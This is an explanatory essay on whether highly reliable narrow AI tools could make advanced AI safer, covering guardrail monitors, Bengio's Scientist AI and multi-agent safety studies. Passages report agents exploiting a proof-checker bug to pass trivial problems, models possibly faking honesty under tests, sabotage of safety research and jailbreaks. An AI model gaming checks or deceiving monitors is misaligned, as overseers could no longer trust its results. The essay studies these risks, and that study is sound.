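# Narrow AI tools as a route to safer advanced AI: what a hundredfold safety gain would require and how it could be measured

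## What is a narrow AI tool, and what does "a hundred times safer" mean?

A narrow AI tool is an artificial intelligence (AI) system built and permitted to do one limited kind of task, with little access to anything else. One example is a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Some AI safety researchers propose making such tools very safe now so that advanced AI will be safer later, either because engineers will use the tools to build more advanced systems or because good tools will make some of those systems unnecessary. The approach is appealing because a limited task has a clear standard of success. An engineer can write down what the tool should do, run it many times and count the mistakes.

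A version of the proposal appears in the discussion under *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.) Byrnes doubts that anyone could write an engineering specification for a system that founds and runs a company by itself for years. One reader answered that engineers should first aim for very high reliability on much narrower tasks, such as 99.99% reliability with respect to certain kinds of hacks in a single run of a language model. The reader granted that this would leave larger problems unsolved, as good vehicle engineering does with cars, but thought it could be a big part of the solution.

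If a tool's success rate on a task rose from 99% to 99.99%, it would fail one-hundredth as often, and in that sense it would be a hundred times safer. But both "narrow" and "a hundred times safer" are vague, and much of the disagreement about the proposal depends on what they mean.

### Three ways of being narrow

People call an AI system narrow for at least three reasons. It may handle only a small range of tasks. It may have little autonomy, so that it does little without a person directing it. Or it may have little access to the world, for example because it has no internet connection and cannot spend money or change files. These properties often go together, but a system can have one without the others, as four familiar kinds of system show.

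| System | Range of tasks | Autonomy | Access to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | One | Very low: a biologist submits each protein and reads the result | Almost none |
| Theorem prover | Mathematics only | Can be high: it may search for days unattended | Almost none on a sealed-off computer |
| Chatbot without added tools | Very wide | Low: it answers one message at a time | Only through what its users believe and do |
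| Coding agent | Mostly software | High | Files, running programs, often the internet |

Only the protein-structure predictor is narrow in every column. The theorem prover can work alone for a long time and may be far better at mathematics than any person, but its mistakes only produce bad proofs, which a separate checking program can reject. Another reader of Byrnes's essay described such systems as bounded in what they can affect, and included an AI that writes software inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The chatbot has an enormous range but little power to act. The coding agent has a fairly narrow subject, but it can still do serious damage if it can delete a company's database.

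An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions with little human direction. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the system's capability and operating environment. It distinguishes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A coding agent that must wait for approval before each command is less autonomous than one that runs unattended overnight, even if both use the same model.

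Much of this depends on the scaffold, the ordinary software that calls AI models for particular steps and passes their results on. A scaffold can add autonomy and access. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, gives the example of Voyager, a scaffold that connected the language model GPT-4 to controls for the video game Minecraft. With Voyager, a model that by itself produced only text could make diamond pickaxes from scratch. Scaffolds also help with safety, because the steps that pass through them are usually text or code, which people can inspect far more easily than the calculations inside a model.

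A scaffold can also restrict what a model does. Suppose a company uses a language model to sort its post, and the surrounding software accepts only five possible labels and discards any other output. The tool is narrow, but only as long as those restrictions hold, because the model inside it can still write poems and computer programs. The protein-structure predictor is narrow because the model itself has no other abilities. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre thinks it is misleading to call language models narrow on the grounds that their training task is to predict words, as some people have, since predicting text well takes so many different abilities.

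Aguirre, a physicist, sorts AI systems by another three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). His main warning is about systems that are high in all three, a combination he believes only humans have so far. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, he gives examples of systems with one property but not the others. An automatic bidder in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, is intelligent. He considers systems with two of the properties more useful but also riskier.

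Under his triple, a narrow system can still be powerful. But the triple leaves out access, which determines how much damage a given mistake can do. His term "Tool AI" is broader than "narrow AI tool" because it includes some general-purpose systems, as long as people keep guaranteed control of them.

A narrow tool can still be dangerous. Aguirre compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger, and the chainsaw, though a tool, can still take off a leg. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) mention in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that AI methods for discovering drugs have also advanced the design of chemical weapons. A drug-discovery program does one kind of task and can't act on the world by itself, so the danger depends on who reads its output.

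### Risk and the risk reduction factor

Engineers who manage industrial hazards usually describe risk by the probability of a bad outcome and its severity. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) explains this practice for readers interested in AI. It is an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and was written by a former risk assessor at the oil company ExxonMobil. Its invented examples include a valve that scalds a worker, with a probability of 1 in 10, and a toxic gas leak that poisons an operator, with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Such figures mean little without a time period, and assessors typically use one year.

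Exposure matters as well. Hendrycks and Mazeika write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where the multiplication signs merely indicate that the three interact. A driver can lower the risk of a crash by driving more slowly (less hazard), choosing safer roads (less exposure) or wearing a seatbelt (less vulnerability). For an AI tool, exposure is how often people use it in situations where it could do harm. With one kind of harm and a steady rate of failure, the arithmetic is simple:

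expected harm per year = exposed uses per year × probability of harmful failure per use × severity of each failure

Risk is the probability of a stated harm over a stated period or number of uses, weighted by severity when harms differ in severity. The risk reduction factor is the risk without a safety method divided by the risk with it. MIRI's essay calls the first inherent risk and the second residual risk. If a method lowers the yearly probability of an accident from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the factor is 100.

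The number of accidents a hundredfold reduction in risk prevents depends on the starting risk. Going from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 prevents a thousand times as many accidents as going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, though both are hundredfold reductions. Industrial assessors therefore also look at the difference between inherent and residual risk, which shows how much risk reduction their money has bought.

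Reliability is often measured in "nines". A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines and 99.99% is four. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's general formula, a system with probability of success p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines. Each additional nine cuts failures tenfold, so a hundredfold cut takes two more. In a million uses, for example, going from 99% to 99.99% success reduces failures from 10,000 to 100. Because the success rate rises by less than one percentage point, it is a poor way to describe safety once a system works most of the time.

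### What a factor has to state

The claim "a hundred times safer" is incomplete unless it specifies the harm, the baseline, the unit, the conditions and the degree of confidence. We can see why by imagining a tool that reads doctors' prescriptions and enters the doses in a hospital's records.

A count of failures measures risk only if the failures are about equally bad, or if the count covers only the harm in question. If the tool makes 1,000 errors, of which 990 are misspelt ward names and 10 are wrong doses, an update that fixes only the misspellings cuts errors a hundredfold, or by two nines, without making patients any safer.

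The baseline is the system or practice that the safer system is compared with. If a new tool enters a wrong dose once in 10,000 prescriptions, it is a hundred times safer than an old version that did so once in 100. It is only ten times safer than clerks who make the mistake once in 1,000, and no safer than a simple program that already has an error rate of one in 10,000. It can be tempting to choose the worst baseline available, because it makes the gain look larger. Industrial assessors use the term "inherent risk" for the risk if nobody does anything about it. For an AI model, that may mean the risk from a version no hospital would have bought, with every safeguard switched off.

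The choice of unit can change the answer just as much. Suppose the old tool handles 10,000 prescriptions a year and gets one dose in 1,000 wrong, or ten a year. A new version gets one in 100,000 wrong, so the hospital's owners extend it to all their other hospitals and clinics, and it now handles a million prescriptions a year. The tool is a hundred times safer per prescription, but the expected number of wrong doses per year is still ten.

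Both figures are correct. The first matters to a patient with one prescription, and the second matters to an official who must answer for the yearly toll. To know whether patients as a whole are better off, we would also need to know who handled the other 990,000 prescriptions before and how often they got the dose wrong.

In air travel, a study co-authored by MIT professor Arnold Barnett put the risk of death at 1 per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977, according to MIT News. For 2018–2022, the same research found a risk of 1 per 13.7 million, according to Fortune (2025). The risk per boarding therefore fell by a factor of about 39. Annual deaths have fallen by a smaller factor because many more people fly now than in the 1970s.

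For agents, safety can also be measured per step or per task. Aguirre points out that an agent needs about 97% reliability at each step to complete a 20-step task correctly half the time. If steps fail independently and any failure spoils the task, 99% success per step means that about 18% of such tasks fail. At 99.99% per step, about 0.2% fail. A hundredfold reduction in the failure rate per step therefore reduces the failure rate per task by a factor of roughly 91, and by less for longer tasks.

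The conditions also matter, because reliability differs from robustness. Reliability is how consistently a system behaves correctly under the conditions it was tested for. A kettle that switches itself off at the boil every morning is reliable. Robustness is how well a system keeps behaving correctly when conditions are unfamiliar or hostile. A front-door lock is robust if it holds against someone who can pick locks. Many ordinary products are reliable but not very robust.

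The difference shows up under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ systematically from those of testing. Byrnes's example is a car that engineers have tested only on a warm, dry indoor track, at under 10 kilometres an hour. It might be 99.99% reliable there and 10% reliable, or not reliable at all, at high speed in cold rain. Similarly, if the prescription tool had been tested only on prescriptions for adults, its hundredfold factor might be correct for them but worthless on a children's ward, where doses often depend on body weight.

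The last addition is confidence in the number. Aguirre asks that a guarantee about an AI system consist of a probability and a reason to believe it, as in other safety-critical fields. Two suppliers might both promise one wrong dose in 100,000 prescriptions, but one has found 100 wrong doses in ten million carefully checked prescriptions, while the other has seen none in 50 trials and extrapolated from there. A hospital should not treat the two tools alike, because the first supplier has much stronger evidence for its promise.

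With all five additions, the claim is longer but much easier to check. The first supplier could say that, on typed prescriptions for adults, its tool enters a wrong dose at most one hundredth as often per prescription as the hospital's current software. It could add that the method used to establish this gives a wrong result at most one time in twenty.

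## How could safer narrow tools lead to safer advanced systems?

A supplier that proved such a claim would have made one hospital task safer. Advanced AI becomes safer only if someone puts the tool to further use, and supporters of the narrow-tools approach have four such uses in mind. Engineers could build larger systems out of safe narrow parts. Researchers could use trusted tools to work on AI safety. Society could use strong tools where it would otherwise use general agents. Or a tool could check an agent's proposed actions and block the harmful ones. These routes depend on different assumptions, so an objection that rules out one may not apply to the others.

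### Components: large systems made of narrow parts

Ozzie Gooen, a forecasting researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, proposed 99.99% reliability in reply to Byrnes. He was thinking of complex systems with robust parts.

Suppose an insurer wants software that handles a claim from the first letter to the payment. It could give the whole job to one agent that can access the customer's file, the company's email and its bank account. Or its engineers could write a scaffold that calls a model separately for each step. One call finds the date of the accident in the letter, another compares the damage with the policy, and another drafts the reply. Each call receives only the text it needs, and none can move money. Ordinary code checks that each answer has the right form before passing it on. The engineers can run every call thousands of times and count its mistakes, and a call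 that goes wrong can do little damage because it has little information and almost no access.

Eric Drexler's 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence: Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, set out a much more ambitious version of this idea. *Bounded AI might be viable*, by Mateusz, summarizes a service in Drexler's sense as one that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. An agentic AGI, by contrast, would pursue open-ended goals with no time limit. Drexler proposed that enough services together, including services that develop new ones, could do what people want from a general intelligence without anyone building a single agent that does it all.

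The components route works if most of the harm would come from mistakes inside the parts, which isn't always the case. In the insurer's system, every call might be correct while the scaffold lets a customer claim for one accident under two policies, so the company pays twice. Gooen expects critics to say that robust parts bring no benefit because everything interesting happens at larger scales. He disagrees, and guesses that this may be a crux between him and Byrnes.

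Mateusz, who wrote the essay at the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, points out that a system's effects depend on what the whole system can do, including its scaffold and any monitoring. A safety figure for the model alone is therefore weak evidence about the safety of the finished product. If every call uses the same model, a trick that works on one call may also work on the rest.

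### Labour: tools that do safety research

In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed that researchers build an AI system just well-aligned enough to speed up research on aligning stronger ones. (An aligned system pursues the aims its developers intend.) Gooen similarly suggests that human researchers could perhaps stop before solving AI safety, once they have built systems that are better than they are at working out what to do about it. He means systems that are very likely better overall, though people might still be better at some parts of the work. He considers it fairly likely that safe AI systems will outperform people at safety strategy and most of the research when perhaps half the years until AI transforms society have passed. He also expects problems with the handover, because many researchers may never accept that an AI system is better than they are, while many other people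 will trust such systems too early.

Some of this work suits narrow tools well. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who calls the general strategy "AI for AI safety", lists jobs that AI systems already do, including grading other models' outputs during training, labelling the parts of a neural network, and reading models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. He also sees promise in forecasting, where events eventually show how good the predictions were. A company could train and test a separate tool for each of these jobs. But Carlsmith's most important application is much broader. It has AI systems come up with research ideas, criticise them, run the experiments and interpret the results, which requires an agent, and probably a very capable one.

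Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable AI systems. In the other, they improve safety, which lets people safely use more capable systems, and those systems improve safety further. He wants the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or slow it down. He calls the best time to try the "sweet spot", when AI systems are strong enough to help enormously but can't yet overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He isn't sure that this period will occur or that it would last long.

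Carlsmith also worries that people may be unable to tell good safety research from bad, and that a misaligned system might deliberately do the safety work badly. Sabotage is less of a concern with a tool that only labels parts of networks than with an agent that runs a whole laboratory. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of MIRI hold roughly that even ordinary human researchers won't make enough progress on alignment, so the world would need a long pause while people find ways to enhance human abilities. Carlsmith thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labour before making a very serious attempt to use it.

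In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that AI should help with safety research, but he doubts that an "AI scientist" will solve the problem. He criticises the plan to build an AI system that is expert at AI research, have it solve alignment, and then release safe AGI. This plan requires a period when the AI scientist exists but powerful agents are not yet in wide use. Barak expects no such period, because AI abilities are uneven, many companies in many countries are competing, and industries adopt the technology at different speeds. He thinks that by the time a superhuman safety researcher arrives, AI will already be at work throughout society, including in places where it could do great harm.

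Barak also denies that there is a single brilliant insight for the AI scientist to find. He compares AI safety to computer security, which relies on many imperfect layers of defence and on infrastructure that takes years to build. For example, researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method of computing digital fingerprints for files, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used MD5 in 2020. An AI scientist that had discovered the weaknesses a few years earlier would have done little to protect those systems, because people were slow to act on the discovery.

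His last objection is that an automated researcher would need broad access even if it worked on a narrow subject. It would have to browse the web, take in outside data and install other people's software, and each of these gives attackers a way in. Mateusz starts out more hopeful but reaches a compatible conclusion, that people don't understand alignment research well enough to automate all of it safely, because they must understand a field well to limit an AI system's effects in it. Mateusz would still automate the parts that people can reliably oversee or check. Narrow tools can therefore take the labour route only as far as safety research can be divided into parts that people can check, and it is unclear how far that is.

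Events have supported Barak's view on timing. By April 2026, the leading companies were trying to get AI models to design their successors as soon as possible, while also building agents for their customers. That month, the podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and the founder of the safety organisation LawZero. Wiblin thought the most likely outcome was that companies would fully automate AI research and feel reassured because the AI had monitored itself and flagged nothing. Bengio called using untrusted systems for this purpose a "crazy, dangerous bet", since models can often recognise tests and may only be pretending to be honest.

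If there is no special period for safety work, it has to go on all the time. Barak therefore wants developers to always devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power to safety research, monitoring and mitigation.

### Substitution: tools instead of agents

Tools could also make the world safer by removing the reason to build something more dangerous. In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark (2024), a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that "tool AI" can do almost everything that people are excited about using AI for. He uses the term for any AI that stays under human control and helps people reach particular goals. His examples include self-driving cars and today's military AI, so his tools can have extensive access to the world. Aguirre, who warns about systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, wants society to make a similar choice.

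Tegmark wants each country to adopt safety standards for AI, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft, with light standards for low-risk tools and strict ones for dangerous tools. He cites failure rates below 0.0001% per hour for jet engines and a meltdown risk below 0.0001% per year for nuclear reactors. AGI would need a numerical guarantee too. Since nobody knows how to control AGI, it would have to wait for approval, as a new drug does, and companies would have a strong financial reason to solve the control problem.

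Tool AI is controllable by definition, so the claim that it won't escape control is almost a tautology. Deciding whether a given system qualifies as tool AI is the hard part. A regulator could not apply Tegmark's standard, however sensible its number, without a reliable way to measure a new model's risk.

Tegmark argues that countries can start regulating AI without a treaty, because each would do so in its own interest and coordinate with others later. He was responding to a reader who asked how so many parties could agree when treaties on nuclear weapons and climate had done so badly. His argument is plausible for medicines, where a country with lax rules mostly harms its own patients. With AGI, a government may fear that its rivals will gain a decisive advantage if it holds back. Tegmark thinks this fear is mistaken because whoever builds AGI first will lose control of it, which makes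 the competition a "suicide race". His proposal therefore depends on governments sharing his view of the danger.

*Bounded AI might be viable* describes an acceptable system in more detail. A Bounded AI would have large effects inside a chosen field and very limited effects outside it. Its designers would have to state how large both kinds of effects could become and how easily people could interrupt them. The less certain the designers are about the limits, the better their means of stopping the system must be.

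One of the essay's examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on cells or miniature organs. It would need to understand the scientific literature and design experiments. A person or a conventional program would check every experiment before it was run. The assistant's designers would try to keep it from being good at persuasion or at copying itself to other computers.

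Mateusz calls the central hypothesis the "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities Conjecture". It holds that a system can be strong enough in some abilities to deliver the main benefits of superintelligence, yet too weak in others to cause a catastrophe. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, shows that a system can be very useful without being dangerous in this way, but not that the same is possible in every important field.

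Software is a harder case. Mateusz would like a programming agent that can write and test software but can't deliberately insert a security hole, yet a programmer has to know what security holes look like to avoid them. The essay calls fields "high-risk" when the useful abilities are hard to separate from the dangerous ones, and gives medical research and software for life-critical systems as examples.

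Part of the evidence for the conjecture is also dated. In early 2025, a model could answer questions at the level of a doctoral student and still play noughts and crosses badly. Gaps like that tend to close in later models, and Mateusz did not claim to know how long they would last. If they close by themselves, developers will have to limit models' abilities on purpose. One suggestion in the essay, not entirely serious, is to train a scientific AI only on Sumerian texts and have a weaker program translate its answers only when they concern medical research. The scientific AI would then struggle to manipulate anyone if it escaped.

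The substitution route builds on a distinction Holden Karnofsky drew in 2012 between a tool, which works out the best action and shows it to a person, and an agent, which works out the best action and carries it out. Critics answered that people would have strong economic incentives to let the tool act, and this remains the main objection to the route.

### Guardrail: a predictor that checks an agent

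A guardrail examines each action an agent proposes and blocks the ones that look too dangerous. The agent can be general and powerful, so this route could help even if companies insist on building such agents. But people have to be able to trust the guardrail. If it were another agent with hidden goals, it might approve harmful actions that served those goals.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guard called Scientist AI. The paper divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (what a system can do in the world), and argues that an AI system needs all three to pose a danger of escaping human control. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it could only output probabilities. It would be narrow in autonomy and access but extremely broad in subject, since it might have to foresee harms involving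 chemistry, computer networks or human psychology.

The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. Each theory gets a weight, which is higher if the theory is simple and fits the data well. Every extra bit of information needed to write a theory down halves its initial weight, so a theory that is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The inference machine then averages over the theories:

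probability of harm = sum over all theories of (weight of the theory × probability of harm if the theory is true)

Suppose two theories about a new solvent are equally simple and fit the data equally well. Under one, a proposed experiment is harmless, and under the other, it has a 40% chance of starting a fire. Averaging the two gives a 20% chance of fire. A model that relied only on the first theory would approve the experiment with unjustified confidence. No computer can go through every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the average. By 2025 researchers had tried such methods only on specialised theories short enough for fairly small networks to generate.

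As a guard, Scientist AI would check an agent's proposed actions against the rules the agent must follow. For example, an agent that must not damage customers' data might propose deleting some old backups. The guard first considers the plausible interpretations of the rule, since "data" might or might not include backups. It then estimates the probability that the deletion would violate the rule under at least one of them. If that probability is above a threshold, the guard rejects the deletion.

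The guard should also reject questions whose premises are impossible or extremely improbable. Calculating a conditional probability involves dividing by the probability of the premise. If that probability is zero, the result is undefined and no answer is more correct than any other, which a clever agent could exploit.

Bengio and colleagues require the guard to be at least as capable as the agent it guards, because otherwise the agent could get around it too easily. A guard for the most advanced agents would therefore have to be among the most advanced AI systems itself. Training one from scratch would cost billions of dollars, and LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of Wiblin's interview. Critics fear that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. In the short term, Bengio's team plans to adapt existing language models as guards, although those models learnt to imitate people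 and may have picked up human goals.

### What the 2026 paper on the predictor proves

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that training is unlikely to accidentally produce a guard that underestimates the dangers it should catch. The argument relies on two features of the training.

If a website claims that a drug is safe, the predictor's training data record only that the website made the claim. The predictor has to estimate separately whether the drug is safe, which should teach it to work out what is true instead of what people would say. Training also never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor "disinterested" because it has no stake in what happens.

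In the paper, the guard compares the odds of a stated harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it gives none. It withholds the answer if the logarithm of the odds would rise by a set amount or more. If that amount were 0.1, for example, the guard would withhold any answer that it expected to raise the odds of harm by about 10.5% or more. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this guard in place, its use as a whole would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a separate limit. The main theorem is:

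probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose all possible predictors are sorted by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal Bayesian ones. R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of loss before training, when the network's settings are random. C is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share at any level. After training, that share is at most C × R at every level, and therefore at most C × R overall. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

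The proof is short and correct, but how reassuring it is depends on the values of C and R, which nobody can calculate in practice. The paper argues that R is small using the example of a guard for a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users, the guard might have to make 100 mistakes about each, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

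Bengio and colleagues say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so tiny because it treats the mistakes as independent. A predictor that had never learnt to recognise slow psychological harm might make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason, and such a predictor could be far more common than the figure implies.

The argument for a small C is that training does not reward a predictor for being dangerous. It would not be enough for dangerous predictors to be rare, because training is very good at finding rare networks. Hardly any random network can translate French, yet training finds networks that can, because every improvement in translation lowers the loss. A coordinated tendency to underestimate harm does not lower the loss, but training could still favour it by accident if it accompanied a feature that training favours.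 The theorem assumes that this effect is limited but does not prove it. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors at one level of loss, but failing to find them would not confirm it.

Even with a small C and R, the theorem does not cover misuse of a good predictor, hostile inputs, interactions between several predictors, or honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power. It also measures harm by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data. If the data contain no sign of some danger, the ideal reasoner may miss it too.

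Small risks can also add up. If a guard with a threshold of 0.1 let through 100 answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.09, and the increases accumulated, the odds would grow about 8,000-fold. The paper must therefore also assume that an ideal predictor behind the guard would stay within the overall limit.

Bengio told Wiblin that he was also working on an agentic version. It would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose actions based on those estimates. He expects similar mathematics to guarantee its safety. The 2026 paper leaves the safety of agents built on the predictor to future work, so the theorem covers only the predictor, not agents that use it or that it guards.

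### What a hundredfold better tool would buy

On three of the routes, the benefit depends on how much of the risk comes from the tool's own mistakes. Let u be the share of the present risk that comes from elsewhere. If the tool's mistakes become a hundred times rarer and nothing else changes, the risk reduction factor for the whole system is:

1 ÷ (u + (1 − u)/100)

The factor is 100 if u is zero, about 50 if u is 1%, about 9 if u is 10%, and about 2 if u is 50%.

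| Route | What becomes a hundred times rarer | Where the remaining risk comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Mistakes in single model calls | The way the parts work together, and the scaffold's own access |
| Substitution | Accidents with the tools | Agents that people still use, and misuse of the tools |
| Guardrail | Harmful actions that the guard wrongly approves | Actions that never reach the guard, and harms it does not check for |
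| Labour | Mistakes in research or checking | Everything that decides whether developers use the results in time |

Suppose a company's agents carry out 100 harmful actions a year, of which the guard wrongly allowed 80 and did not check the other 20. A guard that made a hundredth as many errors would leave about 21 harmful actions, reducing the company's risk by a factor of nearly five. The real gain could be smaller, because an agent that tries many ways of reaching its goal will tend to end up using those the guard wrongly allows. The guard may therefore do worse in use than on a random sample of actions.

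The formula doesn't work for the labour route, because a mistake in research is not itself the harm. Suppose a tool that looks for flaws in safety-critical code used to miss one in ten and now misses one in a thousand. The improvement prevents no harm if developers release their model before the tool has finished, but if they first fix the flaws it finds, and the model goes on to have hundreds of millions of users, it could prevent more harm than a similar gain on any other route.

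## Would the safety of narrow tools carry over to autonomous general systems?

Even a nearly perfect narrow tool would do little for advanced AI if its reliability vanished once engineers built it into something larger or used it somewhere new. Anyone who expects the safety to carry over is relying on four premises:

1. Engineers can make narrow AI tools highly reliable.
2. The tools stay reliable when engineers combine them into a larger system.
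3. The system stays reliable in conditions that nobody has tested.
4. Developers keep using narrow tools, or systems assembled from them, when they could build more general agents.

In their exchange, Steven Byrnes and Ozzie Gooen mostly discuss untested conditions and what developers will build. Byrnes is willing to believe that a language model can be 99.99% reliable at a specific task in a specific situation.

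### How engineers make things that have to work

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is partly a reply to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had criticised AI safety researchers for rejecting the practices of other engineering fields. Achiam wanted hundreds of pages of specifications for how an AI system should behave in each application and how much error is acceptable. Byrnes, who wrote it, had spent six years as a physicist at an engineering firm where his colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere.

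By his account, such engineers first work out exactly what a device must do in every situation they care about, and what heat, vibration or sabotage it must withstand. They then build models that predict the whole device's performance from the tolerances of its components. The models include the chance that a component fails, so the engineers usually add redundancy, safety margins and regular inspections.

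Engineers use the tests mainly to check their models. A vibration test that gave only a pass or a fail would lose most of its value, because a gap between the measured and predicted numbers can reveal a problem nobody had thought of. Engineers also want a realistic full-scale test before they rely on anything. The solar probe team couldn't run one, because a flight through the Sun's atmosphere can't be tried out on Earth, but their component worked the first time.

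A narrow AI tool can go through part of this process. The hospital's prescription reader has a clear job, and its makers can list the kinds of prescription it will meet and test it on many thousands of them. But they usually lack the models, because nobody can derive a neural network's error rate from the properties of its parts, as an engineer can for a bridge. The makers therefore know how often the tool has failed, but not why it doesn't fail more often. The premise that tools can be made reliable is plausible for familiar conditions, but the only evidence of that reliability is test results.

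A reader of Byrnes's essay who had worked on large cloud-computing systems said that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further improvement costs far more than it seems to be worth. Engineers also have to leave out features that are too complicated to prove correct.

Gooen's example of a 99.99% success rate against certain kinds of hacks is harder than it looks, because hackers choose their inputs. If one attack in 10,000 works, an attacker who finds it can use it every time. A success rate on a fixed set of attacks measures reliability, but the tool's owner needs robustness against attacks chosen to make it fail. Byrnes pointed out that despite years of work, nobody had made a language model that users couldn't "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring its rules.

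### Teams of agents that are safe on their own

The best evidence on combination comes from *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), which compared a single AI agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. It repeated the comparison for five of Anthropic's Claude models. In the team, a project manager split the job into eight pieces and gave each to a separate coder. The coders shared a workspace but could not message each other.

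One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 invented patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had a safety goal, to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases, and a business goal, to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

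No program could meet both goals, because catching 95% of the cases requires treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice, and they used the single agent's choice as the standard.

The teams sacrificed more safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program detected 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, missing about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

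In a second job, the agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour from the model's capability or from how its team had done on the other job.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to repair the teams. The table shows the average safety gain over an unrepaired team, in percentage points, with the single agent for comparison. Safety means the share of sepsis cases caught or, for news, the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation.

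| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program. The project manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. Combining the two worked best in both jobs, though it closed only about two thirds of the gap in the news job. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

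The researchers' proposed explanation is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. These differences accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage in the sepsis job, but only 16% in the news job, where the result was not statistically significant. The researchers observed these behaviours without controlling them, so even the sepsis figure does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

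Gooen's proposal involves no teams of this kind, because programmers decide how the narrow calls fit together and remain responsible for the whole. But they can make the same mistake as the teams if they test every call and never test the finished system. The best repair is also awkward for anyone who wants safety through narrowness, because it made the team safer by giving one member, the safety lead, a broader job and the power to change any file in the project.

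*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes a case that suggests noticing a problem isn't enough without such power. Researchers set a group of agents to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread. Other agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. The researchers thought these objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish the cheats or call in a human.

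The case also weakens the common assurance that a separate program will reject a theorem prover's bad proofs. The checker may have faults too, and the agents had every opportunity to search for them.

### A dry track and a cold, wet road

Byrnes answered Gooen's proposal with his example of the car tested only on a dry indoor track. He argued that the car would fail on a cold, wet road, and that its engineers could expect it to work there only if they understood it well enough to predict its behaviour in untested conditions. He stressed that his point applied even to a single car and wasn't about complex systems, such as what happens to a city when everyone drives.

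Byrnes has extreme conditions in mind for his company-running AI, which he calls an "AGI Jeff Bezos". When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written down how he should run a cloud-computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. Much of the value of such an AI would come from doing things its makers had not thought of, so they could not specify its actions in advance or test it in the world those actions would create.

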